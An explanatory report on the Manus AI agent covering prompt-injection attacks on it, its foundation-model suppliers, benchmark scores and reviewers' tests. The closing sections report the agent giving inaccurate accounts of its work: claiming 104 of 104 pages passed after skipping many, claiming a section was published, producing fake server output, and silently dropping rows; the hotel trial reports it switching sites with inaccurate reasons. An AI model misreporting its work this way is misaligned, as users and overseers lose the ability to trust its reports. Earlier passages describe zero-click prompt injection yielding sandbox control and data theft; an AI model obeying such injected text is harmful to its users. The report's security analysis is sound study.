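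An attack called SilentBridge also became public in 2026. According to Adversa AI, the security company Aurascape found the attack in what it called "Meta Manus". Its three variants all used prompt injection and required no clicks from the user. They gave the attacker full control of the sandbox and access to Gmail data, and Aurascape rated each at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Adversa AI's brief summary includes neither a date for the discovery nor a fix, so it is uncertain whether the attack would have worked on the version Meta bought. The finding suggests that prompt injection remained a serious problem after Rehberger's report.

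### What the company did about it

Ji answered a question about these risks in the October webinar, two months after Rehberger's article and a month before Browser Operator came out. He described three defences. Manus checked traffic leaving the sandbox to make it harder for an agent under someone else's influence to send out secrets. It asked users to confirm sensitive actions. It relied heavily on the companies that made its models to build in protection against malicious instructions in web pages.

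The traffic checks addressed the kind of leak that Rehberger had demonstrated, and the company may have added or strengthened them after his report. They would have been less useful for Browser Operator, because when the extension submitted a form or sent an email, the data went from the user's browser to the website without passing through the sandbox.

Manus could ask the user to confirm an action in either browser, provided the scaffolding or the model recognised the action as sensitive. Payments are the clearest example. Manus' May 2026 post *Most People Skip the Browser Operator* describes the agent filling in a hotel booking and stopping at the credit card screen for the user to finish. Adversa AI nevertheless gave Manus no points for controls on individual actions, citing Rehberger's research from the previous year. Adversa may have overlooked later changes, but a pause before payment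 does little to stop an agent from reading private information and revealing it through an action that looks routine.

In the same post, Manus claimed that "nothing sensitive leaves your machine". That cannot be literally true of tasks such as summarising a paid newsletter, because the model ran in the cloud and had to receive the text. Six months earlier, Mindgard had seen the extension send out page text and screenshots, and the extension's Chrome Web Store listing disclosed that it handled web history, user activity and website content.

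Manus did not train the leading models it used, so it was reasonable to rely on their makers for protection, but that protection was incomplete. According to the AI Agent Index, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent to resist prompt injection. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that researchers at the security company Zenity had used text in emails and social media posts to hijack both Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's own browser. They had told Anthropic and OpenAI about the problems in late 2025 and early 2026, but neither company had fixed them by the time of the report. If the model makers could not fully protect their own browser agents, Manus could not expect their models to protect a customer who had given it access to every account in the browser.

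## Which foundation models Manus used: company statements and extracted files

Manus ran on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train and sell access to. The company changed suppliers during 2025 and did not name the language models behind version 1.6, so its October account is the best evidence of which models ran the product Meta bought.

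| Date | Language models the company named | Where it named them |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in testing | Ji's public reply to a user |
| October 2025 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and Grok, without version numbers | Ji's webinar |
| December 2025 | None for 1.6 or 1.6 Max | Nowhere |

### March 2025: Claude and Qwen

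Manus's launch video mentioned "several distinct models" without naming them, so outsiders guessed. On 9 March, The Decoder suggested that the agent used a reasoning model like the one behind OpenAI's Operator, because users could choose between a standard and a high-performance mode. A user called Jian then asked the agent for the code in its sandbox and concluded that it ran on Claude Sonnet. Ji replied publicly that Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work. Ji added that the team was testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found it promising. He did not explain which tasks Manus used each model for.

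Ji's reply is much better evidence of which models Manus used than the extracted files. The instructions and tool definitions that jlia0 posted describe the agent as "Manus, an AI agent created by the Manus team" and don't mention a model supplier. The models ran outside the sandbox, so code copied from it could contain only clues about them. ChinaTalk's *Manus* reported that the exact models were unclear but that the system files pointed to Claude. After OpenAI's research tool used the files in an answer about Manus, one commenter asked jlia0 to prove where they came from. Ji confirmed the basic architecture, which makes the files credible, but he did not confirm every line.

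Some accounts from the launch period name Claude 3.7 instead. Fun with Large Models, in *Is Manus’s $10,000 Invite a Tech Revolution or a Patchwork AI Hype?*, said the model writing a novel's outline was "Qwen or Claude 3.7". Ji was in a better position to know, though Manus may have adopted the newer model soon after he wrote.

### October 2025: American models only

By October Manus had stopped using open-source models, which anyone can download and run, so it no longer used the fine-tuned versions of Qwen. In Zhang's transcript, Ji called Anthropic's models the best choice for agent work and recommended Claude for coding. He preferred Google's Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics and reasoning. He also said xAI's Grok sometimes produced interesting ideas when used for planning.

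Ji described what each supplier did well but did not break down Manus's own usage, so it is unclear how often a typical task used anything other than Claude. The main agent chose and carried out actions, and Ji ranked Claude first for this, so Claude probably did most of the work.

### Version 1.6

Manus did not identify the language models it used in its announcements of versions 1.5 and 1.6. In the December release text, reproduced in APKMirror's *What's new in Manus AI 1.75.0*, Manus calls Max "our most powerful agent yet". Max could have used a stronger model, more computing time, different scaffolding or a combination of these.

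Developers who connected their own programs to Manus had no more choice of model than ordinary subscribers. LiteLLM's *Manus*, a guide for such developers, lists "manus-1.6", "manus-1.6-lite" and "manus-1.6-max". Each name refers to a whole agent, and Manus could change the model inside it without changing the name. For images, however, the company openly credited Google's Nano Banana Pro.

The suppliers in December were probably the same as in October, because only two months had passed and the company announced no change. The exact model versions are harder to infer because the team regularly tried other models and, Ji said, sometimes had access to them before their release.

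### Choosing a model for each part of a task

Ji considered the freedom to use several suppliers an advantage of companies that build applications. They can choose a model for a whole task, part of it or a single step, a practice called routing. He said that Manus ran many internal tests to decide which model to use for each subtask. For example, if a user asked for a report on a chain of shops and uploaded photographs of the storefronts, Claude could do the research and write the code for the charts, while a sub-agent running on Gemini examined the photographs.

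Switching models in the middle of a task raises its cost because the new model cannot use the intermediate results that the previous one stored in its KV cache, so it has to process the whole context at full price. The input for the illustrative 50-call task cost $1.18 at Claude Sonnet's prices with a working cache. Switching once, halfway through, to a model with the same prices would add about 16 cents.

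Frequent switching can cost less than expected. If two models took turns and both kept their caches, each would have to process only the text added since its last turn, and the total would be about $1.46. But cached results expire, which could eliminate the saving.

A sub-agent mostly avoids the problem because it starts with its own short context. The planner, for example, could run on Grok without disturbing the main agent's cache. Manus could therefore use different models for planning, searching or examining images relatively cheaply, while one model handled the main task. Ji mentioned routing single steps only as a possibility, so Manus may not have done it.

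### Why closed models could be cheaper

Ji said Manus chose to use only closed models, which customers access through the developers' services, more because of cost than quality. Open-source models are free to download, but running them costs money.

Ji's argument again depends on the cache. The stored results for a long context take up a lot of memory on the machine that computed them. When thousands of people use a service at once, its operator has to send each new request to a machine that holds the right results, or move the results to another machine. Ji found this very hard to do with open-source software, but the large model companies had already built systems that did it around the world.

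In the 50-call example, an open-source model with no working cache would have to cost less than 40 cents per million input tokens to match Claude Sonnet, which had a full price of $3. This is the most favourable case for Ji's argument, since even a partly effective cache would make the open-source model more competitive. He published no cost comparison and claimed only that closed models were "sometimes" cheaper, at least for Manus. The argument is convincing for an agent that reads far more than it writes, but it would be much weaker for a chatbot with short conversations.

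### Why Manus did not train its own model

At the start of the project, the team considered training an agent model on an open-source foundation. Ji was reluctant because training rounds had been slow at his previous company. He also thought a start-up could easily spend its time raising scores on a benchmark that had little to do with what its customers wanted.

He had another objection to reinforcement learning, the method developers commonly use to train agents. The model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to act in ways that scored well. Developers usually have to decide before training which tools the model can use and what counts as success. Manus could not keep a fixed set of tools because users could add more through MCP, and a model trained on the old set might have handled the new ones badly.

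Ji argued that training a model to cope with unfamiliar tools would amount to building a foundation model and repeating work the company's suppliers were already doing. He said his team had tried fine-tuning a strong open-source model and called it "another trap". That fits the disappearance of the Qwen models between March and October, although he didn't connect the two.

Lance Martin of LangChain, who hosted the webinar, objected that Anthropic made both Claude and Claude Code, its coding agent, so it could train the model on the agent's own tools. Ji conceded that a company with enough resources could try training. Martin also asked whether Manus could benefit from Anthropic's training by giving its tools the same names as Claude Code's. Ji was not certain, but his team avoided doing so because a model trained on one version of a tool might supply the wrong inputs to another version with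 the same name.

### Whether Manus was a "wrapper"

Critics called Manus a wrapper, a dismissive term for a product that adds an interface to someone else's model. TBPN Digest's *Manus AI Claude wrapper with browser tools* (2025) noted that Manus combined Anthropic's model with open-source browser software, and called the result "solid engineering but not a paradigm shift". Fun with Large Models also described the design as relying on simple, widely available sandbox tools.

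Such a product might be easy to copy. Fun with Large Models cited OpenManus, an open-source imitation that developers built in three hours. In a comment under jlia0's files, another developer advertised an agent with "every tool that manus has" and said its core took three days to build. Neither claim shows the copies worked as well as Manus. A list of tools is much easier to reproduce than methods for handling long contexts, which the company revised repeatedly after the launch.

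Manus's dependence on competitors was a more serious weakness. *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon had all launched agent services for consumers by the time of the sale. Google and OpenAI supplied Manus with models, as did Anthropic, which also sold agents. Manus paid these suppliers for the tokens its customers used. Any of them could raise its prices or restrict access, and each could run its own agent without paying another company's profit margin on the model.

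Manus's defenders could reply that the model alone had not produced a comparable agent. Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so other developers had nearly nine months to build something similar before Manus appeared. TBPN Digest, though sceptical, also argued that a good AI product doesn't need its own foundation model, and that there was plenty of unused potential in giving existing models access to Python, web browsers and databases.

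In his July essay, Ji compared progress in models to a rising tide and wrote that he wanted Manus to be "the boat", not a pillar stuck to the seabed. When a supplier released a better model, Manus could adopt it without discarding an expensive model of its own. But the better model also helped every rival that used it, so this strategy did little to protect Manus from competitors.

Manus could also choose among suppliers, which was a more distinctive advantage because Anthropic had little reason to send its customers' work to Gemini. This freedom was probably greatest for specialised subtasks. Losing access to Claude would have forced Manus to replace the model Ji considered best for the agent's central job.

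Manus was a wrapper in the narrow sense that it trained no foundation model. The word is also used dismissively, to imply that the scaffolding around a model adds little. Tests that give Manus and its model suppliers' own agents the same tasks are a partial check on that claim.

### China and the American investment review

Manus was not available in mainland China at the time of the sale. *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* says this was because Manus used models such as Claude, which are not offered there, and that the founders moved the company to Singapore to get access to them. It dates the move to 2024, which is almost certainly a mistake, since *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) dates it to the summer of 2025.

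Access to models may not have been the only motive. Osawa's *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal* reported that the company's leaders had discussed a headquarters outside China. The discussions suggested that the leaders did not want the company's Chinese origins to limit its business in the United States.

Manus had planned to serve Chinese users through a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team, which it announced on 11 March 2025, the day after The Decoder reported Ji's reply about Claude and Qwen. According to TechNode's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen to expand AI capabilities* (2025), the two teams aimed to make all of Manus's functions work on Chinese models and computing platforms. Manus would then not have needed Claude in China, but its engineers would have had to adapt the scaffolding to models that behaved differently. Manus later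 shelved the plan, and by October its main product no longer used Qwen.

Benchmark's lawyers reportedly approved its investment in Manus partly because the company did not train foundation models. The US Treasury Department later reportedly reviewed the investment under rules on American funding of Chinese AI. Manus did some training when it fine-tuned Qwen models, but adapting an existing model is a much smaller undertaking than building a leading system from scratch, which Fortune reported in March 2025 could cost tens of millions of dollars.

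The same fact did not save the sale to Meta, which the Chinese government blocked even though the models behind the product were American.

### The models under Meta

Meta had its own language models and an obvious reason to use them, but there is no public sign that it put them into Manus. It had little time to do so before China ordered the two companies to separate, and by June Meta had told its staff to phase out their use of the agent, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

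The company's documents from that summer suggest that Manus still used models from outside suppliers. *AI capabilities*, a Manus documentation page that was online in June, lists ten models available to customers, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none from Meta. These models power features inside the apps that customers build, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, so the list is only indirect evidence of which models the agent itself used. By July, according to notices collected by Releasebot, Manus was using OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make slides as images. In December it had used Google's Nano Banana Pro for the same purpose.

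In October 2026, after regaining its independence, Manus still advertised that it picked the best language model for each part of a task. Manus Flex, launched on 29 September, lets customers choose the main model themselves, which they could not do when Meta bought the company. They connect an account with a supported model provider and pay that provider directly for using the model.

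## How Manus scored against other agents: benchmark results

Manus's best-known scores come from two tests. When Manus launched in March 2025, the company reported record results on GAIA, a set of short questions for AI assistants. In October 2025, outside researchers ranked Manus first of six agents on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. But Manus completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard.

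### GAIA at the launch

GAIA has 466 questions, each with one short answer that a program can check, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. There is no partial credit. For one question, the agent has to find how many patients enrolled in a particular acne study, which it can do by looking up the study's record on a US government website. Another question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find out which NASA group that astronaut belonged to, and name the member of that group who spent the least time in space.

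The questions have three levels of difficulty. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, a page from a project that tests agents, says that very good language models should be able to answer Level 1 questions, but that Level 3 requires a big jump in ability.

The scores below come from a surviving copy of Manus's launch page and from OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which announced a web research agent a month before Manus launched.

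| Level | Manus, one attempt | Deep Research, one attempt | Deep Research, most common answer in 64 attempts | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 58.0% | 42.3% |
| All | About 73% (estimate) | 67.4% | 72.6% | 63.6% |

The launch page gives no overall score for Manus. OpenAI's averages fit the 165 GAIA questions whose answers are public (53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3). If Manus answered the same questions, it got about 73% of them right. The 86.5% that Steel.dev lists as Manus's overall score is its Level 1 score alone.

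On the same assumption, Manus's lead over a single attempt by Deep Research was six or seven questions at Level 1, less than one at Level 2, and two or three at Level 3. Manus was clearly ahead on the easiest questions, but its leads on the harder ones were small enough that another run might have changed them.

The company ran its own test of Manus and took the rival scores from OpenAI's post. It said it had used Manus's standard mode, with the same configuration that customers had. The two companies may have treated leaked answers differently. OpenAI had found GAIA answers widely available online and blocked several websites so that its agent could not look them up. Manus's launch page doesn't mention any such precaution. There is no evidence that Manus copied answers, but it could have come across them by accident while searching the web.

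News outlets reported these scores without independently checking them. Liu's *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (2025) attributed the claim to the company's website, and eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* repeated the company's numbers.

### Why the company stopped trusting GAIA

In Zhang's transcript of the October webinar, Ji says the team found after the launch that GAIA was "super misaligned" with what customers wanted, and that users did not like the models that scored highly on it. He gave no figures, but the mismatch is plausible because GAIA checks only a short final answer, while a customer who orders a report or a website also cares about its layout, its completeness and whether it needs more work.

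Ji also complained that most benchmarks test reading information more than taking actions. An agent can answer a question about astronauts without changing anything on the websites it visits, but a customer may want it to submit a form or update a record. Manus created its own tests for such tasks and could run them repeatedly because the sandbox was easy to reset. Ji gave no scores from these tests. He considered users' star ratings the best measure.

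Other developers had similar complaints about existing tests. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE*, which introduces a successor to GAIA, criticises simulated environments where pages always load and nothing unexpected happens.

GAIA scores have since risen far above the ones Manus reported. By April 2026 two systems, one from Alibaba Cloud and one from a team at Suzhou AI Lab, had reached 92.36%. Like most of the other leaders, both combined models from several companies. Manus's launch scores are not directly comparable, because the official ranking uses the questions whose answers are secret, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

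### The company's figures for versions 1.5 and 1.6

Speed is the clearest improvement in the company's own figures. Average task time fell from 15 minutes 36 seconds earlier in 2025 to 3 minutes 43 seconds in October, a 76% reduction, according to Chien's *Manus 1.5 AI lands to let you create full-stack web apps* (2025). Chien noted that the company had not disclosed how it measured task time. If it averaged all customer tasks, a shift towards shorter tasks could explain part of the fall.

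Dropping the to-do list must have helped, but it can't explain most of the change. Even if updating the list had taken a third of the actions in every task, and all actions took equally long, removing it would have cut the average only to about ten and a half minutes. The rest must have come from faster models, other changes to the scaffolding or a different mix of tasks.

For version 1.5, Manus also reported a 15% improvement in task quality on its internal benchmarks and a 6% rise in user satisfaction. It later reported that satisfaction rose by over 19.2% with 1.6 Max. That result is more credible because the test was double-blind, so the testers couldn't favour an agent just for being new. But Manus gave only the percentage change, without the scores, the tasks or the number of testers. If the testers used the company's usual five-star scale, the older agent must have averaged less than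 4.2 stars, because a 19.2% rise from 4.2 would exceed five.

The December post shows the internal benchmark results in a chart, without scores in the text. The figures below come second-hand from Dudov, who covered the release for the website Aigazine.

| Category | Previous version | 1.6 Max | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 62.8 | 80.0 | 17.2 |
| Data analysis | 67.0 | 83.0 | 16.0 |
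| Parallel processing | 70.0 | 82.4 | 12.4 |
| Information retrieval | 71.4 | 81.0 | 9.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 72.8 | 82.2 | 9.4 |

Manus promoted Max as especially strong at spreadsheets, but these figures show the least improvement there. The unit is also unclear. A score of 80 might mean that the agent completed 80% of the tasks or that its work earned an average grade of 80 out of 100.

### How the Remote Labor Index worked

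*Remote Labor Index* had a stricter standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most of the researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

Each project included the client's instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one project in which a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, using only pictures of the earbuds from different angles.

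The researchers used Manus as an ordinary product, without adding scaffolding. They gave it the instructions and files, told it which file formats the judges could open, and asked it to finish the job without asking questions and send a download link. Manus produced the vast majority of its work in June 2025 and the rest in September, so the test covered a version older than 1.5. Scale Labs lists it as Manus 1.0 in its public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

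Three judges independently compared each piece of AI work with the professional's. They assessed whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it met the instructions at least as well as the professional's version. The majority decided the result, and the automation rate is the share of projects that passed. The researchers told the judges to forgive small flaws if the professional's work had similar ones, and to stop early if they found a fault that made the work unusable. The average evaluation took 11.4 minutes.

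The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were reliable. Nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also checked the verdicts in more useful ways. They re-examined every piece of AI work that the judges had accepted, and two of them reviewed work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found nothing that the judges had wrongly rejected.

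The researchers concluded from that second check, with 95% confidence, that judges wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of the work. Manus failed 234 projects, and 5.8% of those would be 13 or 14, more than twice its number of successes. The check makes it very unlikely that Manus was good at this work overall, but it was too small to establish an exact score.

### First place by one project

The percentages in the ranking correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. For each agent, the table also shows the price of the professionals' versions of the projects the agent completed, and a rating based on direct comparisons with other agents.

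| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Value of completed projects | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 411 |

Manus finished first by one project, with six successes in 240. The 95% confidence interval for its automation rate is roughly 1.2% to 5.3%, which includes every rival's score except Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Even the gap between Manus and Gemini could be chance. If each of their eight combined successes had been equally likely to go to either agent, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time.

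Manus completed projects worth about 1.2% of the $143,991 total. Its lead over Claude was $440, which a single medium-sized project could account for.

The ratings are better evidence that Manus was ahead, because they also take failed work into account. Judges compared two agents' attempts at the same project and chose the one closer to what the client wanted, or the higher-quality one if both had succeeded. On the resulting scale, professionals score 1,000 and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. By that formula, Manus's work would be preferred to Grok 4's about 56% of the time, to Claude Sonnet 4.5's about 60% and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 64%.

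These judgments were harder to make than pass-or-fail ones. Judges agreed on 56.9% of them, compared with 33% expected by chance, but directly contradicted each other on only 5.9%. The researchers compared a typical pair of agents on just 25 projects. The ratings therefore suggest a modest lead for Manus over the other agents, all of which were far below the professionals.

Alexandr Wang, who announced Meta's purchase of Manus, was one of the paper's five senior authors through his earlier work at Scale AI. The paper appeared two months before the sale, and the deal reportedly came together in about ten days, so there is no sign that the purchase affected the results. It is more plausible that Manus's first-place ranking influenced the purchase, since Wang had reason to know about it.

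### Why most of the work failed

The researchers grouped the faults that judges described in about 400 evaluations. Of the work evaluated, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% was inconsistent from one file to another. Some work had more than one fault. The figures cover all the agents together, so Manus's own pattern may have been different.

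One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings made of basic shapes, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed between views. Many failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant viewing a building from several angles or playing a game. The agents succeeded mostly at sound editing, image generation, report writing, data collection, and writing code for interactive charts.

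The index included relatively little of the work that Manus advertised. The researchers left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and back-end web development because the judges could not easily inspect it. They also left out jobs that required discussion with the client. Manus's customers could correct a website or ask for a different chart, but in the test the agent had only one attempt and no help.

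The choice of tasks can greatly change a score. Brand and Burnham compare the index with GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks, while the same model at a medium setting completed 2.5% of the projects on the index. Manus would probably also have done far better on research and writing. Its low score on the index is good evidence that Manus could not replace a 3D artist or an animator, but much weaker evidence of how well it made spreadsheets and reports.

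### Later versions and newer rivals

Scale Labs also tested the two versions that came out shortly before the sale. The table compares them with other entries in its ranking.

| Agent or model | Projects completed | Automation rate | On sale by 29 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 6 | 2.50% | Yes |
| Manus 1.5 | 6 | 2.50% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, medium setting | 6 | 2.50% | Yes |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 7 | 2.92% | Yes |
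| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 10 | 4.17% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.80% | No |

Manus 1.6 Max, the strongest agent Meta bought, completed one more project than the version tested in the summer. Manus had announced that Max "dramatically improves one-shot task success", meaning success on the first try without help. The index doesn't support that claim for freelance projects, such as animating a pair of earbuds, but Max could still have become much better at other work, such as spreadsheets.

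Manus also no longer led its rivals. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November, completed two more projects than Manus 1.6 Max. Neither this gap nor Manus's one-project lead in October is large enough to establish which agent was better.

The large increases in scores came after the sale. The index's organisers published results for three newer models in July 2026, as Clark reported in *Import AI 464* (2026). He gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives it as 15.8%. Scale Labs has since added Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The leading model now completes 51 of the 240 projects, compared with seven for Manus 1.6 Max.

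These scores overstate how far the models alone have improved, because the organisers changed the test conditions. In the first tests, the average piece of work cost $2.34 to generate. By July 2026 the budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. An agent could then work for up to 24 hours on a machine with more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. A separate critic agent also reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Manus came with its own sandbox and tools, so comparing its December score directly with the later ones would be unfair to it.

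The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human ones. The researchers tuned it on four agents, including Manus 1.6 Max, so that it accepted about the same share of work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human judges. An AI judge that is accurate for older agents can therefore accept far too much work from newer ones. Manus has not explained how it graded its internal benchmarks. If it used an automated grader, it could have overestimated the improvement from one version to the next in the same way.

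### How much the scaffolding added

Manus depended on other companies' models, so the best way to measure how much its scaffolding helped would be to test the same model on the same tasks with Manus's scaffolding and with a simpler one. Neither GAIA nor the Remote Labor Index made that comparison, but some of their results are relevant.

The strongest evidence in Manus's favour is that it was rated 68 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the researchers' scaffolding, though Manus was probably running mainly on an older version of Claude. Most of its work dates from June 2025, when the researchers first tested it, about three months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. Better scaffolding could explain how a weaker model produced better work.

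But the rival models were tested in a poor setup. Brand and Burnham report that the models in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software installed. Mazeika and colleagues gave some of them a desktop to control with a mouse and keyboard, and others a command line with tools for generating images, speech and video. Neither was well suited to professional 3D or design files. Manus may have scored higher partly because it was a finished product, while these models ran in test setups.

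ChatGPT agent is a fairer comparison because it was also a finished product, with its own virtual computer and a model from one of Manus's suppliers. Manus completed six projects to ChatGPT agent's three, and the ratings imply that judges would prefer Manus's work about 58% of the time. This is some evidence that Manus added more than a simple interface to other companies' models. But Manus, unlike ChatGPT agent, could use Claude, so some or all of its advantage may have come from the model rather than the scaffolding.

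The researchers tested one model, GPT-5, in two kinds of scaffolding. It completed four projects with the command line and two with the desktop, but its ratings were only five points apart. This suggests that changing the scaffolding had little effect on the general quality of the work. Manus led the better GPT-5 setup by 73 points, so either its scaffolding was unusually good or Claude was better suited to the tasks.

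Any advantage Manus had over a well-equipped rival had probably become small by the time of the sale. According to Brand and Burnham, the researchers lengthened the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5. It then completed nine projects, compared with seven for Manus 1.6 Max. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed ten in Cowork, Anthropic's agent product. Manus could also use Anthropic's models, but these results don't suggest that its scaffolding got more out of them than Anthropic's did.

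An agent can also score higher by using more computing, without being better designed. On the hardest GAIA questions, OpenAI's Deep Research improved from 47.6% to 58.0%, just above Manus's score, when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Manus reported results from a single attempt at each question, but one attempt can include any number of searches and checks. The company did not publish how many tokens each answer used, so it is impossible to tell whether Manus was more efficient than Deep Research or just did more work.

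Task length may also have mattered less on the index than Manus's design would suggest. Its engineers put much of their effort into keeping the agent on track through dozens of steps. But the Center for AI Safety compared newer models' results with the time professionals had needed, and found that longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones. Coding and digital art that would take a person hours were sometimes easy for the models, but they could not transcribe a piece of music. Better planning would not have enabled an agent to do that if its model could not detect wrong notes.

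## What reporters' tests, users and usage figures show

Outsiders could try Manus in March 2025 only by invitation, and the company seemed to favour prominent influencers, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. After trying a couple of prompts, its writer thought Manus was the best general-purpose agent for operating a computer that he had used, but glitchy and unpredictable. The heise online trial had similarly mixed results. Lazzaro (2025) wrote on 20 March, in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*, that users' tests had exposed unreliable performance and questionable results.

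In April the United Nations University asked Manus for a critical analysis of Llama 4, Meta's newly released family of models. The agent searched research papers, developer forums and blogs, and wrote a detailed report in about 15 minutes, which matches the company's average for that month. In June a reporter ran a longer test for Bloomberg's *AI agent put to the test* (2025), which described the agent as handling complex tasks "with impressive dexterity".

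### Eleven hotel bookings

Triptease's *Can Manus.ai's autonomous AI agent navigate your booking engine?* (2025) describes a more systematic trial from July. Triptease, which sells software to hotels, asked Manus to book a room for 15 to 17 September on 11 hotel booking systems, using the same wording each time. Manus reached the guest details form on eight of them, though it struggled on three of those. The user then had to supply the personal and payment details.

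Calendars caused much of the trouble. In a smooth run, the agent took 13 steps before handing over to the user. In a difficult one it took 34, because it kept losing the dates and selecting them again. Manus gave up on one system that required the length of the stay instead of showing two months side by side.

CAPTCHAs stopped the agent on two other systems. It then left the hotel's website and tried to book through Booking.com, giving reasons for the switch that Triptease's tester considered inaccurate. A traveller who wanted to book directly would have to notice the switch. OpenAI's Operator had reached the booking page on every system that Triptease tried in April, and it got past the CAPTCHAs that stopped Manus.

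Manus succeeded in eight of 11 attempts (73%), but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 90%. The trial is much better evidence of how Manus failed than of how often. The CAPTCHA problem also continued after the summer, since Manus warned of similar interruptions even with Browser Operator.

### Small apps built with version 1.5

Reviewers of version 1.5 mostly tested its new ability to build web applications. Dogra (2025), in *I Built a Working App in 4 Minutes, Thanks to Manus 1.5*, used the cheaper Lite agent to make a travel planner for India. The user enters a place, the number of tourists and the dates, and the app gets an itinerary from Google's Gemini and displays it as a timetable. Manus finished in about four minutes. The app worked, and the agent changed its colours to orange and grey on request. Dogra did not say whether the itineraries were practical,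 which would have depended largely on Gemini.

In *Can AI Build a Retro macOS Web App in 10 Minutes?*, DataFunTalk gave Manus a harder task: building a web page that imitated the Mac desktop of the late 1990s, with movable windows, a notepad, a calculator, an AI painting program and user accounts. Manus wrote a design document, set up the server and database, and fixed its own programming errors. The work took about ten minutes.

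The reviewer then tried each part. The notepad saved documents, the calculator did basic arithmetic, and the painting program drew a cat on the moon despite a typing error in the request. A second user could register with an emailed code and could not see the first user's data. These results are good evidence that version 1.5 could build a small application with a working database, as the company had advertised. The reviewer complained that it used up tokens quickly, but neither article says how many credits it spent.

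The two apps took four and ten minutes, in line with the company's claim that tasks had become much faster. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), an outside benchmark of everyday tasks published in January, found that Manus took 8 minutes 20 seconds on average. That is more than twice the company's October figure, although the benchmark's tasks may have been longer than those of typical customers. Manus also had the highest score for factual accuracy among the agents tested, 0.731.

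### Two weeks on live websites

Version 1.6 had been on sale for only two weeks when Meta announced the purchase, so the most detailed account of prolonged use came later. For The Rio Times' *Manus A.I. Review*, a reviewer gave the agent administrator access to two live news websites for two weeks in March 2026. The software may have changed since December, but version 2.0 was still six months away.

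The agent's most serious fault was reporting unfinished work as complete. A reviewer asked Manus to check and repair all 180 pages of a four-language website for search engines, and it reported that 104 out of 104 had passed. It had skipped the pages whose file names were words instead of numbers, and those had most of the problems. It also reported that it had published the Italian section, when it had only packed the files into an archive on its own machine. When the reviewer objected, it produced what looked like output from the server, listing files that were not there.

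On the other website, the agent had to correct 43 articles and list them in a table. The table had 37 rows, and no message explained the missing six, which the reviewer found only by counting the rows. The agent had also been told to write search phrases of two to five words, but for 21 of the 37 listed articles it instead cut the old phrases off after about 40 characters.

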